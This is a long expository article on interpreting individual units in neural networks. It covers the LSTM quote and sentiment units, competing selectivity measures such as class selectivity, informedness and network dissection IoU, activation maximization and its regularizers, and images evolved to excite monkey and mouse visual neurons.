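A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a set of numbers, its state, from each step to the next. Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained such networks to predict the next character in *War and Peace* and in the source code of the Linux kernel. They concentrated on a design known as long short-term memory, or LSTM, in which each unit has a memory value c that changes at every character according to

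c(new) = f · c(old) + i · g.

The current character and the network's previous state determine f and i, which lie between 0 and 1, and g, which lies between −1 and 1. One can choose weights by hand that make a unit track whether the text is inside a quotation. At the opening quotation mark, f = 0 and i = g = 1, so c becomes 1. Inside the quotation, f = 1 and i = 0, so c stays at 1. At the closing mark, f and i are 0, so c returns to 0. Karpathy and colleagues wanted to know whether ordinary training on real text would produce similar units.

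Karpathy and colleagues coloured each character of a text by a unit's value to see what the unit responded to. One unit switched on inside quotations. Another started high at the beginning of a line and declined until the next line break, and others responded inside comments or to the depth of indentation in code. The quotation unit tracked a passage of about 230 characters, although training propagated errors back through only 100. The researchers suggested that the unit had learned from short quotations and generalised to longer ones.

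Coloured passages show that such units exist but not how reliable they are. The network's predictions are better evidence that it keeps track of distant characters. It predicted closing brackets and line breaks much better than a model that could see only the last 20 characters. Lines in *War and Peace* are about 70 characters long, so that model usually couldn't see where a line began when predicting its end. These results don't show which units are responsible. Many units also have no obvious role, and *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) notes that some of the units Karpathy and colleagues examined seemed to represent nothing meaningful.

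Two years later, *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017) reported a unit that responded to a much more abstract feature. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever spent a month training a network of 4,096 LSTM units on 82 million Amazon reviews. They trained it only to predict the next byte, which in English text is usually the next character.

Radford and colleagues then ran labelled reviews through the network and trained a simple classifier to predict from its final state whether each review was positive or negative. Training penalized the classifier in proportion to the total size of its weights, which tends to push the weights of unhelpful units to zero. When they examined the remaining weights, they found one unit that corresponded to sentiment. On film reviews from IMDB, its values formed two separate humps, one for positive and one for negative reviews.

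A threshold on the sentiment unit alone classified 92.30% of the IMDB reviews correctly, against 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. In 10,000 reviews, using all the units would reduce the number of mistakes from 770 to 712. The other units add little to what the sentiment unit provides, but they could contain much of the same information. The comparison therefore doesn't support Radford and colleagues' conclusion that the network stored almost all its information about sentiment in one number.

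Radford and colleagues also had the network write reviews with the unit fixed at 1 or at −1 throughout. At 1, the network produced lines such as "Best hammock ever!", and at −1, it produced complaints about broken products. Control in the negative direction was incomplete, since one complaint opened with "Great little item". The researchers thought this might be because the training data had more than five times as many five-star as one-star reviews. Even so, the experiment shows that the unit affects what the network writes.

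Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, ran the missing comparison by removing the sentiment unit. The classifier detected sentiment almost as well without it, and sometimes better. A classifier that used 100 random units also did better than one that used only the sentiment unit.

One hundred weakly selective units can together predict a review's sentiment accurately. Suppose each unit's activation averages 0.15 after a positive review and −0.15 after a negative one, with random variation of standard deviation 1. The sign of a single unit's activation then matches the sentiment only 56% of the time, so a search for selective units would miss it. If the variation is independent from unit to unit, averaging 100 such units reduces its standard deviation to 0.1, and the sign of the average is right 93% of the time. Real units vary together to some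 extent, so each would have to be somewhat more selective to reach the same accuracy.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, call the effects of this removal "equivocal". They also warn that when several units carry the same information, removing one can make that information look unimportant. The removal and steering results are compatible because the two experiments test different things. Donnelly and Roegiest showed that a classifier can detect sentiment without the unit, but they did not show that the network can write a consistently negative review without it. Their result does rule out the claim that almost all the information about sentiment is in one unit.

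They also found that the unit does less than its name implies. The network's final state is especially sensitive to the end of a text, according to the summary published by Kira Systems, where both worked. Radford and colleagues had suspected this when their method did less well on long documents. A long review that praises a film but ends with a complaint about the cinema's seats could therefore mislead a classifier.

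Researchers now usually look for sentiment in a direction rather than in a single unit. In *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2024) found that in a range of language models, one direction captures most of the sentiment, with positive at one end and negative at the other. They also found that changing the activations along this direction changes the models' behaviour.

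### Holding several items at once

Radford and colleagues called it an open question why their network represented sentiment so neatly in a single unit. They guessed that the LSTM's design might play a part, since it updates each unit's memory separately. Bowers, who had defended grandmother cells in the brain, studied a different cause, the task a network has to perform.

In 2014 and 2016, Bowers and his colleagues examined recurrent networks built to model human short-term memory. Gale and colleagues, who include Bowers, report that many units were perfectly selective for one letter or word. For example, every input containing the letter "j" activated one unit more strongly than any input without it. The face unit made thousands of mistakes, so it was far less selective. But the perfectly selective units appeared only when the network had to recall a series of words. When Bowers and colleagues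 trained a network on letters or words one at a time, they found no such units.

Their explanation is the blending problem from the eight-object example, where the key and the shoe together looked like a lamp. It can arise even if activations add up, as in this code for four words:

| Word | Distributed code | Localist code |
|---|---|---|
| cat | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| dog | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 0 |
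| sun | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0 |
| map | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 |

In the distributed code, "cat" and "dog" add up to 1, 1, 1, 1, and so do "sun" and "map", so the sum doesn't identify the pair. Bowers and colleagues call this problem the superposition catastrophe. Superposition here means adding the patterns of items held at the same time, not representing more features than there are units. The localist code avoids the problem because every pair has a different sum.

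If the network processes only one word at a time, localist and distributed codes both work perfectly, and training does not favor the localist one. When the network has to recall lists of words, every ambiguous blend causes errors, and training changes the weights to reduce those errors.

Other codes can also keep combinations of words distinct. If the patterns for the four words were 1000, 1100, 1110 and 1111, every combination would have a different sum. "Cat" and "dog" would give 2, 1, 0, 0, for instance. But if a unit's activation can't go above 1, the same pair gives 1, 1, 0, 0, which is the pattern for "dog" alone. A localist code still works with that limit. It also needs few units for 26 letters, though many for a large vocabulary. However, it doesn't represent the order of the items, since an active "j" unit shows that "j" is in the list but not where.

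This may help to explain why Gale and colleagues found no units nearly as selective in AlexNet, an image network that assigns each photograph to a single class. It is a weaker explanation for why Zhou and colleagues found more object units in a scene network. A bedroom contains a bed, a lamp and a window at once, which might favour object units, but the network's convolutional layers keep a separate activation for each region of the image, so a bed on the left and a lamp on the right need not blend. The need to avoid blending should therefore be weaker than in a network that has to remember a list of words.

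## How unit selectivity is measured and why the measures disagree

Zhou and colleagues counted 141 object detectors among the 256 units in the last convolutional stage of a network trained to recognize scenes. Gale and colleagues examined AlexNet, a network of the same design trained to name objects, and concluded that its hidden layers contain no object detectors. The two groups measured selectivity in different ways. The difference in training doesn't explain the disagreement, because Zhou and colleagues also found object units in their own object-trained network, including 15 for dogs.

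### Measures based on classes

The simplest measure compares averages. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, adapted it from indices that neuroscientists use for cells. They average a unit's activation over the test images of each class and compute the class selectivity index,

index = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is the highest class mean and μ_rest is the mean over all the other classes. If the unit is a feature map, they first average over its positions. The index is 0 for a unit with the same mean for every class and 1 for a unit that only one class activates. Leavitt and Morcos add 10⁻⁷ to the denominator, because a dead unit, which never activates, would otherwise require dividing zero by zero.

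Zhou and colleagues based their count on top-60 precision, the fraction of the 60 images that most activate a unit that raters judged to fit one concept. About 60% of the units in each layer met their 75% threshold. Gale and colleagues used ImageNet's labels instead of raters, so their precision is the share of the 60 images that belong to the most common class.

Localist selectivity is much stricter. A unit is localist for class A if every member of the class activates it more than any non-member does:

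min a(x) over x in A > max a(x) over x not in A.

A single unusual photograph can violate this condition, so Gale and colleagues also used a graded version, recall at perfect precision, which is the fraction of images in the class that activate the unit more strongly than every image outside the class.

Informedness treats the unit as a yes-or-no test. The researcher picks a threshold, and the unit "fires" when its activation exceeds it. The hit rate is the share of class members that make it fire, the false-alarm rate is the share of non-members that do, and specificity is 1 minus the false-alarm rate. Then

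informedness = hit rate + specificity − 1,

which is 0 if the unit fires equally often for members and non-members, and 1 if it never makes a mistake. Researchers report the highest value over all classes and thresholds.

### Two invented units

Suppose a collection has 1,000 classes with 1,000 photographs each. A teapot unit has an activation of 10 on one teapot photograph in ten and 0 on everything else. A violin unit has an activation of 10 on 80% of the violin photographs and 5% of the photographs from other classes, and 0 on the rest.

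| Measure | Teapot unit | Violin unit |
|---|---|---|
| Class selectivity index | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Top 60 images from the class | 60 | about 1, breaking ties at random |
| Localist | no | no |
| Hit rate | 10% | 80% |
| False-alarm rate | 0% | 5% |
| Informedness | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| Share of firings that are right | 100% | 1.6% |

The teapot unit has a mean of 1 for teapots and 0 for every other class, so its index is (1 − 0) / (1 + 0) = 1, even though it doesn't respond to 90% of the teapots. A class that always activates a unit weakly can have the same mean as one that occasionally activates it strongly. The top 60 images don't show the difference either, since all of them are of teapots.

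The violin unit fires for 800 violins and for 5% of the other 999,000 photographs, or 49,950 false alarms. Only 1.6% of the 50,750 photographs that activate it therefore show violins. Its informedness is still 0.75, because the false-alarm rate divides the 49,950 false alarms by all 999,000 photographs without violins. If half of the photographs showed violins and the unit's hit and false-alarm rates stayed the same, 94% of the photographs that activated it would show violins.

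A unit's selectivity for one class also differs from how much information it provides about an input's class. A unit that always fires for 500 of the 1,000 classes and never for the rest has an index of only about 0.33, but knowing whether it fired halves the number of possible classes, which is one bit of information. A unit that fires for every member of one class and nothing else has an index of 1, yet provides only about 0.011 bits on average because it rarely fires.

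Morcos and colleagues acknowledged this limit of the index and repeated their analyses with mutual information, which measures how much a unit's activation reduces uncertainty about the class. Batch normalization, a technique that rescales activations during training, lowered the units' class selectivity but raised their mutual information. Whether it makes single units more informative therefore depends on whether the researcher cares about one class or all of them.

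### No object detectors in AlexNet

Gale and colleagues ran about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs through AlexNet and kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly. They analysed randomly selected units from its last three hidden layers: 233 of the 256 in the convolutional layer conv5, 2,738 of the 4,096 in the fully connected layer fc6, and 2,239 of the 4,096 in the fully connected layer fc7. A unit in a fully connected layer has one activation per image rather than a map of activations. Leaving out the misclassified photographs probably made the units look more selective than they are, which strengthens any finding of low selectivity.

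Many units in AlexNet are selective by the averaging measure. In fc7, 1,487 of the 2,239 units had an index above 0.9, but only 14 had a top-60 precision above 0.9. No unit in any of the three layers was localist. The highest recall at perfect precision was 0.08, for a unit in fc7 that responded to Monarch butterflies. Its index was 0.9 and its precision was 0.97, but at least one photograph of something else activated it more strongly than 92% of the butterfly photographs did.

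Gale and colleagues used jitterplots to show what such numbers leave out. Each dot in a jitterplot represents one photograph. Its horizontal position shows the unit's activation, and its vertical position is arbitrary, to reduce overlap. For a localist unit, all the dots for one class would lie to the right of all the others, with a gap between the two groups.

They examined unit 1199 in fc6, which also prefers Monarch butterflies. Its index is 0.92, and 59 of the 60 photographs that activate it most show Monarchs, so it easily meets Zhou and colleagues' criterion for a detector. Its average activation is about 39 for Monarch photographs, which together with the index implies an average of only about 1.6 for everything else. But the jitterplot shows Monarchs across the whole activation range, from 0 to 95, and 72 of the 1,241 Monarch photographs do not activate the unit at all.

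No threshold makes unit 1199 a good test for Monarchs. A threshold just below the top 60 photographs gives one false alarm but misses 95% of the Monarchs. The threshold that gives the highest informedness, 0.82, catches most of them, but Gale and colleagues report that over 99% of the photographs above it show something else. They report that this proportion was also over 99% for the unit with the highest informedness, 0.91, and at least 96% for every unit.

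They call this share a false-alarm rate, although their methods section defines that term by dividing by the number of non-members. The figure for the best unit also seems slightly too high. An informedness of 0.91 means that at most 9% of the other photographs, about 65,000, exceed the threshold. If that many did, along with all 1,241 Monarchs, 98% of the firings would be wrong.

The discrepancy is small, but this test is demanding because Monarchs make up only 0.17% of the photographs. A unit that fired for every Monarch and for only 1% of other images would be an impressive detector by most standards, but 85% of its firings would still be wrong. The misses are better evidence against these units, because a class's share of the collection does not affect how often a unit misses it.

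Gale and colleagues also tested a method that needs no photographs. They used activation maximization to generate 100 images for each unit, and asked volunteers whether the images had an object, an animal or a place in common. Five or six people judged each set. At least 80% of a set's judges said yes for 59.3% of the units in the output layer, where each unit stands for one class, but for only 4.3% of the units in conv5 and 3.1% in fc6.

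For these units, the volunteers' answers usually agreed with one another but often not with the other measures. In conv5, the object they named matched the unit's most activating photograph about a third of the time and never matched the class with the highest mean activation. For example, everyone saw an object in the images for one conv5 unit, which was labelled "dogs". Its most activating photograph showed a flat-coated retriever, but its highest class mean was for "monitor". These conv5 figures rest on only about 11 units. The instructions also required a "no" when images shared just a colour, shape or texture, so the low numbers don't show that the other units lacked a recognisable preference.

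Gale and colleagues' conclusion is well supported for whole ImageNet classes but less so for objects in general, because most of their tests count only those classes. Suppose a unit responds to all dogs, and its top 60 images are spread evenly over 20 breeds. Zhou and colleagues' raters would give it a precision of 1. The class-based version of precision would be 3/60 = 0.05, because ImageNet labels each breed separately.

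They also allow that some units respond strongly to features that are more common in one class than in others. For instance, Unit 1199 may respond to something about Monarchs' wings that other pictures share. They write that how selective a unit must be to count as a detector is a matter of terminology, and suggest that one reasonable standard would require a threshold at which the unit has more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms. They consider 8% recall at perfect precision too low.

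The letter and word units that Bowers and his colleagues found in recurrent networks easily meet that standard. But Gale and colleagues caution that those networks were very small, so they may differ from AlexNet because of their size rather than because they had to hold several items at once.

### Matching units to labelled pixels

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced a measure that doesn't depend on the classes a network learned. It uses Broden, a collection of images assembled for the paper that covers 1,197 concepts. People had marked the pixels that belong to each object, part or material. Textures and scenes have labels for the whole image, and a program labelled every pixel with one of 11 colours. A pixel can have several labels, so a black pixel on a cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

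The procedure runs every image through the network and records each unit's feature map. For each unit, it finds the activation that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the collection. It enlarges each map to the size of the labels and marks the region above this threshold. It then compares the marked regions with the pixels of each concept by their intersection over union:

IoU = (pixels in both the active region and the concept) / (pixels in either),

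with both counts summed over the images. If a unit is active on 100 pixels, an aeroplane covers 150 and they share 50, the union is 200 pixels and the IoU is 0.25. The unit gets the label of its best-matching concept, and Bau and colleagues call it a detector if the IoU exceeds 0.04.

An IoU cut-off of 0.04 is low. If a unit's active region and a concept cover equal areas, the unit can meet it with less than 8% of its active region on the concept. Bau and colleagues chose the cut-off for comparing networks, and found that other cut-offs changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks. Networks trained to classify scenes had more distinct detectors than those trained to classify objects, and networks trained with batch normalization had fewer than those trained without it.

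IoU can understate a unit's selectivity for a large concept. Suppose sky covers 20% of all pixels and a unit is active on 1% of all pixels, only ever on sky. The intersection is 1% and the union is 20%, so the IoU is only 0.05.

To check the automatic labels, Bau and colleagues showed people 15 images for each unit of a scene-trained AlexNet, with the most active patches highlighted. Among the 194 conv5 units that already had a label raters agreed with, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels that people had written. In the first layer, they accepted 37% of the automatic labels and 82% of the human ones. The automatic procedure can only assign concepts from its collection, so a unit that responds consistently to something outside that collection gets a low score.

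Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) extended the method in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*. They replaced the hand-marked pixels with the output of a segmentation network, which labels the pixels of any image automatically. They used 1,825 concepts and enlarged the active region to the top 1% of positions. They applied the method to VGG-16, a network with 13 convolutional layers, trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene.

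The 512 units of the last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and eight colours. Two layers earlier, the units matched 28 kinds of object, 25 parts, nine materials and eight colours. These figures count distinct concepts, and several units can match the same one. The method also works on networks that generate images. In a middle layer of a network that generates kitchen pictures, Bau and colleagues found 19 units specific to objects and 41 specific to parts of objects.

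Bau and colleagues' most detailed example is unit 150 in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, which matched aeroplanes with an IoU of 9.0%. None of the network's training labels was "airplane", though some were for scenes where aeroplanes are common, such as airfields and hangars. They then tested the unit on ImageNet, which has two aeroplane classes, airliners and warplanes. A threshold on the unit's highest activation in each image separated these two classes from the others with 85.6% balanced accuracy, the average of the hit rate and the specificity.

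### How both results can be true

Gale and colleagues took their counterexamples from *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), another paper on the same method. They chose the unit with the highest IoU for "bus" in each of three networks and checked it against ImageNet's three bus classes.

| Network and training | Mean activation, buses | Mean activation, other images | Index | Top-60 precision |
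|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet, objects | 72.5 | 22.8 | 0.52 | 0.00 |
| GoogLeNet, scenes | 41.0 | 11.8 | 0.55 | 0.27 |
| VGG-16, scenes | 157.6 | 15.2 | 0.82 | 0.53 |

All three units are more active on buses, but none meets the 75% threshold that Zhou and colleagues set. The unit in the GoogLeNet trained on objects is three times as active on buses as on other images, yet none of the 60 photographs that activate it most shows a bus. Sixty photographs are a tiny part of ImageNet, so a few images of something else can fill the list. Broden may also lack whatever activates the unit most, in which case "bus" could be the best label available and still describe the unit poorly.

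The aeroplane unit looks no better by Gale and colleagues' standards. Its balanced accuracy of 85.6% corresponds to an informedness of 0.71, since balanced accuracy equals (informedness + 1) / 2. That is below the 0.82 of unit 1199, which Gale and colleagues refused to call a Monarch detector. If the aeroplane unit's hit rate and specificity are both 85.6% and aeroplanes make up two of 1,000 equally common classes, only about 1.2% of its firings are responses to aeroplanes.

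However, the unit's match with aeroplanes is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Its active region covers 1% of the pixels. If aeroplanes covered the same share and the two were unrelated, their IoU would be about 0.5%. The actual IoU of 9.0% is about 18 times higher. Even the segmentation network, which was built to outline objects, has an average IoU of only 23.4% with human labels for objects.

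Bau and colleagues call a unit a detector if its strongest activations fall on a concept much more often than chance would predict, and more than on any other concept they tried. This is a reasonable standard for summarising what a layer responds to or for comparing networks. Gale and colleagues use the word for a unit whose activation alone shows whether an image contains the object. VGG-16 can have many detectors in Bau's sense and none in Gale's. A reader who sees a unit labelled "airplane" will probably assume Gale's sense, so the label should be accompanied by the unit's hit rate and the share of its firings that are correct.

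The network may not need such a unit, because later layers combine many activations. The aeroplane unit, with a hit rate and specificity of 85.6%, multiplies the odds of an aeroplane by 0.856 / 0.144 ≈ 5.9 when it fires. If the initial probability of an aeroplane is 0.2% (two classes in 1,000), four such units all firing would raise it to about 71%, provided their errors were independent. Real units in one layer often make the same mistakes, so reaching that probability would probably take more than four.

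## Finding the input that excites a cell or unit most

The best label for a unit depends on which inputs researchers have tried, as the GoogLeNet "bus" unit showed. Neuroscientists had run into this problem decades earlier. Researchers in both fields have since tried to solve it by constructing the input that most excites a cell or unit instead of searching for it in a collection.

### Trying objects by hand

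In 1969, Charles Gross and his colleagues described a cell in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex that did not respond to any of their usual patterns of light. When one of them waved a hand at the screen, the cell fired vigorously. They then spent hours testing it with paper cut-outs, and it responded most to the shapes that looked most like a monkey's hand. They had found the right stimulus by luck, as Hubel and Wiesel had with their glass slide.

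Keiji Tanaka made the search more systematic. He and his colleagues recorded a cell's responses to many objects, picked the object that excited it most, and simplified an image of that object step by step. They kept each simplification that left the response about as strong and stopped when any further simplification weakened the response. The remaining image was the cell's "critical feature".

Suppose a cell fires at 40 spikes per second for a water bottle. It fires at about the same rate when the experimenter removes the label, then the colour, and then replaces the outline with an upright oval topped by a short bar. Without the bar, the rate drops to 12. The experimenter can conclude that the cell responds to an oval with a bar rather than to bottles specifically. But the method only removes or simplifies features of the objects tested, so if the cell would fire at 90 for a striped oval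 and none of the objects had stripes, the experimenter would never find out.

Simple critical features could explain why many cells respond to pictures with nothing obvious in common. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* gives the example of a cell that responds strongly to pictures of a centipede, a truck and a bridge. The pictures may share a contour or texture that people don't notice when they look at each one as a whole.

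There are too many possible images to test them all. Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019) calculated in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network* that even a 100 × 100 pixel patch has about 10³⁰¹⁰ possible images if each pixel is black or white, and about 10²⁴⁰⁸² if each can be any of 256 shades of grey.

### Climbing the activation

With an artificial network, a researcher can calculate how each pixel affects a unit and change the image accordingly. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, called this activation maximization. They looked for

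x* = arg max h(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ,

where x is the image written as a list of pixel values, h(x) is the unit's activation and ‖x‖ is the norm, or length, of the list (the square root of the sum of the squared values). They took h to be the weighted sum plus the constant, before the network applies the function f.

The simplest case is a unit with two inputs, weights (3, 4) and no constant, so that h = 3x₁ + 4x₂. Without a limit on the input's norm, there is no best input, because scaling up an input that gives a positive activation always increases the activation. For example, (6, 8) gives 50 and (60, 80) gives 500. If the norm must be 1, the best input points in the same direction as the weights. Dividing (3, 4) by its norm of 5 gives (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5. *Visualization Regularizers for Neural Network based Image Recognition* (2016) gives this solution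 for any unit in a network's first hidden layer and notes that such a formula is hard to find for later layers.

For later layers, Erhan and colleagues used gradient ascent. The gradient lists how fast the activation rises as each input value increases. For the example unit it is always (3, 4). Starting from (1, 0), where the activation is 3, a step of 0.1 times the gradient leads to (1.3, 0.4). Rescaling this to norm 1 gives about (0.96, 0.29), with an activation of 4.04. The next two steps raise the activation to 4.56 and 4.80, and further steps bring it closer to 5. In a deep network the gradient changes with the image, so the program has to recalculate it at every step. The procedure is the same as in training, except that the weights stay fixed and the image changes.

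Erhan and colleagues tried the method on two kinds of network, trained on either handwritten digits or 12 × 12 patches of natural images. They started from random pixels, rescaled the image after every step to the average norm of the training images, and stopped when the activation was barely rising. They ran this from nine random starts for each unit and kept the image with the highest activation.

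Erhan and colleagues were surprised that most starting points led to roughly the same image, even for units in the third layer. Some of the images for the digit networks resembled digits, and some of those for the patch networks showed corners. With patches of 20 × 20 pixels, however, different starting points no longer led to a single image. They suspected that the method had worked because their data were simple.

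Researchers still use Erhan's formulation, although *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) omits the norm limit. For the output units of a classifier, *How convolutional neural network see the world* (2018) recommends maximizing the class's raw score instead of its probability. If a network gives "cat" a score of 2 and "dog" a score of 1, the probability of a cat is 73%. Lowering the dog score to −2 raises that probability to 98% without changing the cat score.

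### Why the images turn to noise

In networks trained on photographs, activation maximization often produces something like coloured static, even though the activation is very high. This happens because many tiny changes add up. Suppose an image has 150,000 values between 0 and 1, and the gradient for each value is 0.01 or −0.01. Changing every value by 0.01 in the helpful direction raises the activation by

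150,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 15,

and a person would hardly see any difference. Photographs almost never contain such patterns, so training gives the network little reason to ignore them. A norm limit doesn't help much, because static can have the same norm as a photograph.

Most remedies favour images that look more like photographs. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) introduced several because earlier images had been hard to recognize. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) compares that work with other methods, including a penalty on total variation, the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. A row of pixels with values 0, 1, 0, 1 has a total variation of 3, while 0, 0, 1, 1 has a total variation of 1. The program maximizes the activation minus a multiple of this penalty, which favours smooth areas. Blurring the image between steps has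 a similar effect.

Another remedy is to shift the image randomly by a few pixels before each step. Suppose a gradient step adds stripes one pixel wide, brightening every other pixel and darkening the rest. After a shift of one pixel, the next step adds the opposite pattern, and the two cancel. A broad shape hardly changes under such a shift, so the steps that add it reinforce one another.

Fourier parametrization, which Chris Olah and colleagues used in 2017, represents the image as a sum of waves, from broad to fine, and adjusts the strength of each wave instead of each pixel. In photographs, a wave's strength is roughly proportional to 1/f, where f is its frequency, so the program multiplies each wave by 1/f. The program applies this factor twice, when it calculates the gradient for the wave's strength and when it turns the new strength into pixels. Under plain gradient ascent, a wave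 of frequency 1 therefore grows 100 times as fast as a wave of frequency 10 that would raise the activation equally. The program can still reach any image, but it builds broad shapes first. Feucht and Bau note that Olah's method combined many earlier remedies and that the OpenAI Microscope website used it to show the units of several networks.

Nguyen and colleagues (2016) used a generator, a network that turns a list of numbers z into an image G(z). They changed z to maximize h(G(z)), so the result was always an image the generator could produce. *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity* explains that a generator of this kind was trained to reconstruct ImageNet photographs from the activations of a layer in CaffeNet, a close copy of AlexNet. The resulting pictures are much easier to recognize, but this is partly due to the generator.

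| Remedy | What it can add that did not come from the unit |
|---|---|
| Smoothness penalty or blur | Even surfaces and soft edges, even if the unit responds to fine texture |
| Random shifts | Patterns that look the same after a small shift, even if the unit depends on exact position |
| Fourier parametrization | Broad shapes and gradual shading |
| Generator | Realistic objects, materials, lighting and backgrounds |

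The unit with weights (3, 4) shows how a generator can mislead researchers. Suppose the generator can only produce inputs whose two values are equal. Its best input of norm 1 is (0.71, 0.71), which gives an activation of 4.95, or 99% of the maximum. A researcher would conclude from this input that both values affect the unit equally, but the second has more effect. Even a very high activation therefore doesn't show that every detail of the picture comes from the unit. To check a detail, the researcher can remove it and measure the activation again, as Tanaka did with his objects. Later experiments directly tested a separate question, whether the pictures help people predict a unit's responses.

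### Units with two preferred inputs

Even a perfect search finds only the input that excites a unit most, and that input can omit other features the unit responds to. For example, a unit with activation max(3a, 2.9b) responds to either of two features, a and b. Among inputs (a, b) of norm 1, the best is (1, 0), with an activation of 3. The input (0, 1) gives 2.9, so the unit responds almost as strongly to b alone, but the best input contains no b.

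Starting from several random inputs helps only if the researcher looks at all the results. If a and b are both positive at the start, gradient ascent ends at (1, 0) about 51% of the time and at (0, 1) about 49% of the time. Keeping the best of nine results, as Erhan and colleagues did, would miss b more than 99% of the time. They also suggested averaging the results or showing them all. The average of the two peaks, rescaled to norm 1, is (0.71, 0.71), which gives an activation of 2.12, lower than either feature does alone.

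Studying the unit's responses close to the optimum does not help either. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) argues that activation maximization does not show which changes to an input leave the response intact, and that one proposed fix, measuring how the activation curves around its peak, is too simple for higher layers. In the example, a small turn away from (1, 0) lowers the activation exactly as it would if the unit responded only to a, and b has no effect until the turn reaches about 46 degrees.

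A diversity term makes the program look for several inputs at once and penalizes them for being alike. Suppose it looks for two inputs, x and y, and maximizes

h(x) + h(y) − 0.5 (x · y)²,

where x · y is 1 for identical inputs of norm 1 and 0 for inputs with nothing in common. Two copies of (1, 0) score 3 + 3 − 0.5 = 5.5, while (1, 0) and (0, 1) together score 3 + 2.9 = 5.9. The program now finds both features.

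If the penalty is too strong, however, it creates differences that don't reflect the unit's preferences. The unit with weights (3, 4) has only one best input, but if the penalty has a weight of 2 instead of 0.5, the highest-scoring pair consists of two different inputs, each with an activation of about 4.6 instead of 5. A researcher who saw only the two pictures might think the unit had two preferred inputs, so the activations should accompany the pictures.

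*Multifaceted Feature Visualization* starts from real images instead. It groups similar images that activate a unit, then starts a separate search from the average of each group. For a unit that represents grocery stores, one search might start from rows of fruit and another from shop fronts. This finds separate peaks in the unit's activation without requiring the results to differ, but it can miss any kind of input that the image collection lacks. Researchers later used a related technique to examine units in CLIP, a network trained on captioned images.

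### Synthesizing images for living cells

Gradient ascent requires the network's weights, and nobody knows the equivalent for a living cell. Ponce and colleagues instead combined an image generator with a genetic algorithm, which selects and recombines the best candidates over many generations. The generator turned 4,096 numbers, which they called an image code, into an image of 256 × 256 pixels.

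Each experiment began with 40 images made from random grey textures. A monkey looked at a fixed point while each image appeared for a tenth of a second, and the researchers counted the cell's spikes from 70 to 200 milliseconds after it appeared. The codes for the ten images with the best responses went into the next generation unchanged. A computer produced 30 new codes by mixing and randomly altering old ones, favoring those that had drawn more spikes. This continued for up to 250 generations, over one to three hours.

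Before using the method on monkeys, they tried it on CaffeNet. Most of the evolved images excited their target units more than any of over 1.4 million photographs did. Xiao and Kreiman (2020) later tested the method more extensively in *XDream*, again using network units instead of cells, because such experiments would be impractical in animals.

Ponce and colleagues then ran 46 experiments on inferior temporal cortex in six monkeys, recording from single cells in some and small groups of cells in others. In 45 experiments, responses to the evolved images changed reliably over time, and the average increase for each monkey was between 25 and 84 spikes per second. They also compared the strongest response to any evolved image with the strongest response to any of a set of ordinary reference images. The evolved image produced a significantly stronger response in 24 experiments and the reference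 image in one, while the difference was not significant in the other 21.

Noise could make an image look successful even if it were no better than the others. Suppose a cell averages 6.5 spikes during the counting window for every one of 40 images, with the random variation typical of spikes. If each image appears once, the highest count will usually be about 12 or 13, nearly twice the average. But noise alone wouldn't make the average response to a whole generation of images rise as it did in these experiments. Ponce and colleagues also retested one cell two days later, showing each evolved image 10 to 12 times. Images from later generations still drew stronger responses than those from earlier ones.

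On three different days, the images evolved for that cell all showed a brown object topped by a smaller pink or brown region with dark spots. Among 2,550 natural images, the cell responded most to the faces and torsos of monkeys. Images evolved for other cells included a black dot on a tan background and shapes that nobody could name. For one recording site, the evolved images somewhat resembled a familiar animal-care worker in a protective mask and gown. Photographs of this person drew slightly stronger responses than the evolved images did.

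The generator's influence is visible in these pictures. A cell in one side of the brain responds mainly to the opposite side of the visual field. The image generated for one face-selective cell has something like a face in its left half, which is easier to recognize with the right half covered. This cell responded mainly to the left half, so much of the detail on the right probably came from the generator and chance.

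Ponce and colleagues also tested whether an evolved image could predict a cell's responses to new photographs. They ranked the photographs by how similar their activations in a layer of AlexNet were to those of the evolved image. Of the photographs, cells responded most to the closest matches. This result is better evidence about a cell's tuning than the evolved image alone, although the evolved images still drew the strongest responses.

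Two other groups trained networks to imitate brain cells and then used the gradients of those networks. Walker, Cobos and colleagues (2019), in *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models*, studied the primary visual cortex (V1) of mice. According to ScienceBlog's *Deep neural networks uncover what the brain likes to see*, the team showed the mice about 5,000 natural images while recording thousands of cells. They trained a network with three layers shared by all the cells and a separate linear readout for each cell. They then generated each cell's most exciting image by optimization and showed these images to the mice.

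An earlier version of the paper, *Inception in visual cortex*, reports that the images excited their target cells significantly more than the best stimuli from a linear model. One of the researchers told Medical Xpress (2019) that some of the images were checkerboards or sharp corners, although researchers in the field had expected simple edges at this early stage of vision. A linear model can find only a single template, such as (0.6, 0.8) for the example unit, so the comparison shows that the cells' nonlinear behaviour matters even in V1.

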